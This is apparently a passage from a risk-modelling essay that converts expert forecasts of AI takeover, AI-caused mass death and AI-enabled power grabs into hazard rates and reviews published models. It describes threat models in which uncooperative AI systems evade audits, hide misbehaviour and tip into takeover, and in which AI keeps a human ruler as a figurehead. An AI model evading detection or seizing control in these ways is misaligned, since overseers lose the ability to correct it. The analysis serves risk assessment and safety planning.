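Converted to yearly risks, the tournament's extinction forecasts are about 1 in 20,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 2,500 for the AI experts. Globaia compares these with 1 in 10,000 a year, which it gives as the tolerated risk for one existing dam. Globaia took the method from a Lancet commission on threats to health, which reported in October 2026. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) explains that the commission turned to experts and superforecasters because it had no historical record to model.

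But the superforecasters also gave a figure of one in a million for 2030. Five years at 1 in 20,000 a year would come to about 1 in 4,000, which is 250 times as high. The comparison with a dam may be fair for an average year of the century, but it greatly overstates the risk the superforecasters expected in the next few years.

Yearly rates are still useful for comparing forecasts that cover different periods. Anderson points out that Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent within a decade is over three times what the tournament's AI experts gave for the whole century. Ten percent over ten years is about 1.05 percent a year, while the experts' 3 percent over 75 years is about 0.04 percent a year, so Hubinger's yearly rate is roughly 26 times theirs.

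### A curve that belongs to nobody

The medians for 2030, 2050 and 2100 may come from three different people. Suppose a panel has three experts, who give these answers.

| Probability (percent) | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Hazard after 2050 (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1 | 2 | 30 | 0.67 |
| Expert B | 0.1 | 5 | 6 | 0.02 |
| Expert C | 3 | 8 | 10 | 0.04 |
| Median of the answers | 1 | 5 | 10 | 0.11 |

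The medians are the same as LEAP's for rapid progress, but nobody on this panel thinks the hazard after 2050 will be 0.11 percent a year. Expert A thinks the main danger comes late, and the other two think it will be nearly over by then. A modeller could easily miss this, because the medians rise with time as long as each person's probabilities do, and a sensible-looking curve can always be drawn through them.

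Adamczewski ran into a version of this problem with the forecasts of automation. Adamczewski admits that "the median expert thinks" is a simplification, because no expert answered a question about the years in the headline result. A modeller who has the individual answers can fit a curve to each expert, run the model once per expert and then summarise the results. If the modeller has only the published medians, the best option is to try several curves.

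### From deaths to takeover

If AI takes over in 20 of 100 equally likely futures, and half of those takeovers kill more than a tenth of humanity, then takeovers kill that many people in 10 of the futures. To work back from the probability of such a deadly takeover to the probability of any takeover, the modeller divides by d, the chance that a takeover kills more than a tenth of humanity.

Some AI-caused mass deaths would involve no takeover, for example if terrorists used AI to design a virus. If s is the share of the forecast that does come from takeovers, then

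P(takeover) = s × P(mass death from AI)/d.

No survey of these experts gives a value for s or d. The next table applies the formula to the LEAP experts' estimate of 10 percent for 2100 under rapid progress.

| Chance that a takeover kills more than 10% of humanity (d) | Takeover by 2100 if all the deaths come from takeovers | Takeover by 2100 if half of them do |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11% | 6% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% |
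| 25% | 40% | 20% |
| 10% | 100% | 50% |

One survey answer is therefore compatible with any probability of takeover from 6 to 100 percent. The upper extreme is a useful check on whether someone's estimates are consistent. Someone who gives mass death a 10 percent chance, expects all of it to come from takeovers, and thinks only one takeover in ten would cause it must believe that takeover is certain. Most people would rather revise one of those three estimates than accept that conclusion.

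The discussion of the 2026 summit's survey provides a little evidence about d. One AI safety researcher thought that about a quarter of takeovers would lead to extinction. The chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity includes the chance of extinction, so for that researcher d would be at least about 25 percent.

Freitas-Groff used the same collection of historical comparisons to estimate the probabilities of human extinction and AI control separately. The average estimate for extinction by 2070 was between 0.03 and 4 percent, depending on the method, and the average estimate for AI controlling the resources people now have was between 16 and 26 percent. Freitas-Groff considers this gap a distinctive result of the exercise and thinks the risk of existential catastrophe, including permanent disempowerment, should lie between the two ranges.

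Dividing the extinction figure by the control figure would not give a reliable estimate of d, how deadly takeovers are, because the control figure is an expected share of resources. An expected share of 20 percent could mean a one in five chance that AI controls everything, or near certainty that it controls a fifth of everything. Only the first would be a takeover. The historical comparisons still support a low d, since one species or organisation has often come to control others' resources without wiping them out.

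The deaths may also come long after the takeover. Growiec and Prettner assume a hazard of extinction that begins at the moment of takeover. If the hazard of mass death after a takeover were 2 percent a year, 18 percent of takeovers would have killed a tenth of humanity within ten years and 63 percent within 50. A modeller should then use a much lower d for 2030 than for 2100. A single value would underestimate the probability of early takeovers, because the deaths they cause would not yet appear in the forecast.

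### Adding power grabs

A plotter with an obedient AI workforce might seize power before any AI system does. Statisticians call two events competing when whichever comes first can rule the other out. To include both in a model, let a be the hazard rate of AI takeover and g the hazard rate of a power grab. If both are constant, the probabilities that each event happens first, and does so within t years, are

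P(takeover first) = a/(a + g) × (1 − e^(−(a + g)t)),

P(power grab first) = g/(a + g) × (1 − e^(−(a + g)t)).

The part in brackets is the chance that at least one event happens. The fraction in front divides that chance between the events in proportion to their hazards.

Suppose experts give AI takeover and a power grab a 20 percent chance each by 2100. Adding the two gives a 40 percent chance that at least one happens. If the events are independent, the formula gives 18 percent for takeover first and 18 percent for a power grab first, or 36 percent in total. Addition gives 4 percentage points more because it double-counts the chance that both would have happened.

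The events probably aren't independent, because both need very capable AI. If such AI has a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2100 and neither event can happen without it, a 20 percent chance of each event implies a 40 percent chance once the AI arrives. If the events are otherwise independent, the chance of at least one is then 64 percent with the AI and zero without it, or 32 percent overall. Two answers of 20 percent can therefore give a 40, 36 or 32 percent chance of at least one event, depending on how the modeller assumes the events overlap.

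The wording of the questions also matters. A respondent asked to estimate the chance of AI takeover by 2100 would presumably count a takeover that came after a coup, but the formula's first line excludes such takeovers. An organiser could avoid this mismatch by asking which event will come first, if either happens, and then how likely the other would be to follow.

The 18 percent probability that experts in the Delphi study gave to catastrophic power centralisation by 2030 is hard to turn into a value for g, even though it comes from a large panel and has a date. As a hazard rate, it is about 4 percent a year, which would imply a 62 percent chance by 2050. Few of those experts can have meant that a coup is more likely than not by then. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as averages of experts' beliefs, not calibrated frequencies. They also accept that harms at the same level of their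 scale may not be equally severe. Authoritarian lock-in shares the top level with a million deaths but may belong closer to 100 million.

The other candidates for g have different faults. Tom Davidson's estimate of a 10 percent chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States has no date, and the forecasts of democracies turning authoritarian include decline unrelated to AI. For now, any value for g is a guess, so the modeller should try a wide range of values.

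### Would a coup prevent a takeover?

The two-hazard formula leaves out anything that happens after the first event. Some people who have discussed AI-enabled coups argue that this is nearly right, because a successful coup would make a later AI takeover much less likely. The new ruler could end the race between domestic companies, which is one of the main reasons for releasing AI systems before they are safe. The coup would also be good evidence that the AI systems were obedient, since they handed over power despite an excellent opportunity to keep it. They would have had that opportunity because a plotter whom most people oppose can't rely on those people to supervise the systems carrying out the coup.

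Others doubt that the risk would fall much. A coup in one country wouldn't end the race with other countries unless the ruler was already far ahead of them. AI systems with their own goals might also keep the ruler in place as a figurehead, especially for dealing with foreign governments, until they no longer needed one. It isn't clear whether such an event should count as a power grab or as the first stage of an AI takeover.

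A modeller can represent the disagreement with one more number, r, the hazard of AI takeover after a coup divided by the hazard before it. r is 0 if a coup ends the danger, 1 if it makes no difference, and could be 2 if the new ruler dismantles safeguards. In the previous example, where each event would have a 20 percent chance on its own, the probability of AI takeover by 2100 is 18, 20 or 22 percent when r is 0, 1 or 2. The value of r matters much more if coups are likely. If a coup would have a 60 percent chance on its own, the three results are 13, 20 and 26 percent.

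Small differences in r can still reverse a policy conclusion. Suppose an AI takeover does 100 units of harm and a coup does ten. If r is 0, the expected harm is 18 from takeovers and 1.8 from coups, a total of 19.8. Preventing all coups would raise the chance of takeover back to 20 percent and the total expected harm to 20, which is slightly worse. If r is 1, preventing all coups would reduce the expected harm from 21.6 to 20. Anyone who thinks that human dictators could be as bad as AI rulers would favour preventing coups in either case.

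That calculation treats the coup as the cause of the lower risk. The argument about obedient AI doesn't support this, because obedient systems would be unlikely to take over with or without a coup, so preventing one would add almost no takeover risk. A model that uses r to compare policies should therefore include only the effects that a coup causes, such as an end to the race at home. Many safeguards, such as audits of AI systems for hidden goals, would also reduce both risks, and a model should let them lower a and g together.

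### Low, middle and high anchors

The model now has enough parts to run. To compare anchors fairly, all three should use the same event, so each of these comes from a forecast of AI killing more than 10 percent of humanity:

- Low: the 2022 tournament's superforecasters (0.01, 0.73 and 2.13 percent).
- Middle: the LEAP experts with no assumption about progress (0.3, 2 and 5 percent).
- High: the LEAP experts if progress is rapid (1, 5 and 10 percent).

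We assume that takeovers cause all these deaths and that half of takeovers are this deadly, so we double each figure. For power grabs, we assume a 1, 5 or 10 percent chance by 2050. These values are illustrative and don't come from any survey.

| Probability (percent) | Takeover by 2030 | Takeover by 2050 | Takeover by 2100 | Power grab by 2050 (assumed) | At least one by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
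| Low | 0.02 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 4 | 10 | 5 | 8.8 |
| High | 2 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 19 |

The high anchor gives a probability of takeover by 2100 about five times as high as the low anchor does. The ratio rises to about seven for takeover by 2050 and 100 for takeover by 2030. So the choice of anchor matters most for the near future, which is the period a government can do most about.

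Changing d widens the range further. If 90 percent of takeovers are deadly, the low anchor gives 0.8 percent by 2050. If only 25 percent are, the high anchor gives 20 percent, about 25 times as much. Allowing for overlap between takeovers and power grabs makes little difference by 2050. Even in the high case, it only lowers the total from 20 percent, the sum of the two probabilities, to 19. A modeller with limited time would do better to work on d and the anchor, since the competing-event formula matters only when the probabilities are large.

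A modeller could defend a value above the high anchor. The concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration gave a median probability of 32 percent that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity before 2100. If half of takeovers killed that many people, the probability of takeover would be 64 percent.

A modeller can also pool the anchors. If the three are equally credible, the average chance of takeover is 0.9 percent by 2030, 5.2 percent by 2050 and 11 percent by 2100. These averages are the right figures for calculating expected harm, but they hide disagreement between the anchors that matters for decisions. Suppose a safety programme is worth its cost only if the chance of takeover by 2100 is above 8 percent. The programme is worth funding at the pooled figure but not at the low anchor. A government that knew this might first pay for research to find out which anchor is right.

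Pooling also changes the shape of the curve. Suppose one expert thinks the hazard is a constant 2 percent a year and another thinks it is a constant 0.02 percent. Someone who trusts them equally starts with a hazard of about 1 percent a year. Fifty years without a takeover has a 37 percent chance on the first view and a 99 percent chance on the second, so if that happens, the weights become 27 and 73 percent and the pooled hazard falls to about 0.56 percent a year. The curve then seems to show a dangerous period ending, though both experts think the hazard is constant.

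Separate scenarios are especially useful when people disagree about how AI works. Field found one camp that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. An average of their probabilities describes a partly controllable AI that perhaps neither camp believes in. A better model would give each camp its own scenario, with its own hazard rates and estimate of how much a given safeguard helps, and average the results only at the end. Since many of Field's respondents fitted neither camp, two scenarios may be too few.

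### What published models use

No model published in 2025 or 2026 seems to fit a curve to an expert survey's medians for several dates. The Lancet commission's yearly rates come close, but they are based only on the figures for 2100. Other authors cite surveys as a reason to take the risk seriously, then choose their own inputs.

Growiec and Prettner had no expert estimates for the four inputs to their formula for doom, so they guessed them: the chances that transformative AI arrives, that it takes over, that its goals conflict with ours, and that it fails to correct good goals that later go wrong. They could arguably have used a survey for the first input, because their definition of transformative AI closely resembles that of high-level machine intelligence in the AI Impacts surveys. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. The guesses reproduce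 well-known people's overall probabilities of doom, but Growiec and Prettner warn readers not to attribute the guesses to those people.

One of the scenarios, "Nothing Ever Changes", matches the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. It gives transformative AI a 20 percent chance of arriving and sets the model's other three unknowns at 10 percent each, so takeover has a 2 percent chance. But infinitely many combinations of the four values give the same total. For example, the total would also be 0.38 percent if transformative AI were certain to arrive, had a 50 percent chance of taking over, and had a 0.38 percent chance of failing in each of the other two ways. The superforecasters' figure is therefore consistent with both a 2 percent and a 50 percent chance of takeover.

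The match also mixes two events, because the superforecasters estimated the chance that AI reduces the human population below 5,000, while Growiec and Prettner's total includes permanent disempowerment with people still alive. None of this undermines their main argument, because they decline to predict the probability of doom. They ask how much risk a planner acting for humanity should accept in exchange for faster growth, and how much the planner should pay to remove that risk. Their model leaves out deliberate misuse by people, so it doesn't cover power grabs.

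The economist Charles Jones also asks what a reduction in risk is worth. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites the AI Impacts medians of 5 and 10 percent but doesn't use them. The model has a single 1 percent risk of extinction after about ten years, with a range from 0 to 2 percent, which Jones calls relatively conservative. If x is the share of national income that goes on reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

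x/(1 − x) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and the value of life is measured in years of average consumption. With cautious values of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1 percent for the risk and 180 for the value of life, the right-hand side is 1.8 percent. In the full model, effectiveness depends on how much people spend. With Jones's central values, the best choice in that model is to spend 15.8 percent of national income a year, or 8.3 percent if the risk is 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent.

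Under the full equation, the superforecasters' 0.38 percent risk would justify spending about 5 percent of national income, and the AI researchers' 5 percent risk would justify about 33 percent. Both spending figures are probably too high, because Jones's model assumes the risk arrives within about a decade, while the superforecasters' estimate covers the rest of the century and the researchers' covers a hundred years. The researchers' estimate is 13 times the superforecasters', but the spending it justifies is only about six times as high. Jones adds that a modeller could include other threats to humanity by lowering the value placed on the future, since people saved from AI might die of something else.

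*Dynamical models of AI governability* (2026), by the research organisation EleutherAI, takes its inputs from the observed behaviour of AI systems instead of surveys. It divides the AI labour that builds future AI into a cooperative pool and an uncooperative one. Uncooperative work is what later, better audits would flag as misbehaviour, and it tends to produce successors with the same fault. The uncooperative pool starts at 5 percent of AI labour, an estimate based on the misbehaviour that AI companies report.

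Each generation of AI helps to build the next. Cooperative systems accidentally produce some uncooperative ones, which EleutherAI calls leakage. People and cooperative systems also find misbehaviour and fix it, while uncooperative systems develop ways to avoid detection. A simplified case shows how these forces balance. Let k be the share of cooperative work that leaks, and let O be the share of misbehaviour that people and cooperative systems manage to fix. If AI does all the work, both pools reproduce equally well and every fix turns uncooperative work into cooperative work, the uncooperative share q settles where

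q/(1 − q) = k(1 − O)/O.

With leakage of 5 percent and fixes for 20 percent of misbehaviour, q is about 17 percent. Halving the leakage lowers q to 9 percent. In the full model, O falls as the uncooperative pool grows, because a larger pool is better at hiding. The lower O lets the pool grow further, so a small change can lead to a takeover.

With EleutherAI's central estimates, the uncooperative share settles at about 25 percent, well above EleutherAI's 10 percent threshold for high risk. The companion article *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control* reports that the system tips into full takeover if uncooperative work becomes 3 to 4 percent better at reproducing itself. The article puts little weight on the results as predictions, because there is hardly any evidence about the size of that advantage. The calibration also treats all of today's misbehaviour as self-reproducing,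 which EleutherAI accepts isn't true yet, and the model assumes that governments and companies never change policy in response to warning signs.

The 25 percent is a share of AI labour, so a modeller can't use it as a probability of takeover. Such a model is useful because its inputs are smaller and easier to study. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* argues that people who disagree about the overall risk could argue about quantities such as leakage instead, then see how much their disagreement changes the outcome. Researchers could also run new audits on old AI models to estimate how much misbehaviour the original audits missed.

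A modeller could combine the surveys with a model of this kind by assuming that the hazard of takeover at any time is proportional to the uncooperative share. If that share rose from 5 to 25 percent, the hazard would rise fivefold. The modeller would then choose the multiplier so that the cumulative probability matches a survey estimate, such as 10 percent by 2050. This would take the timing of the risk from the behaviour of AI systems and its total size from the experts. But nobody knows whether the danger grows in proportion to the uncooperative share. It might stay near zero until uncooperative systems are strong enough to win, and then rise very quickly.
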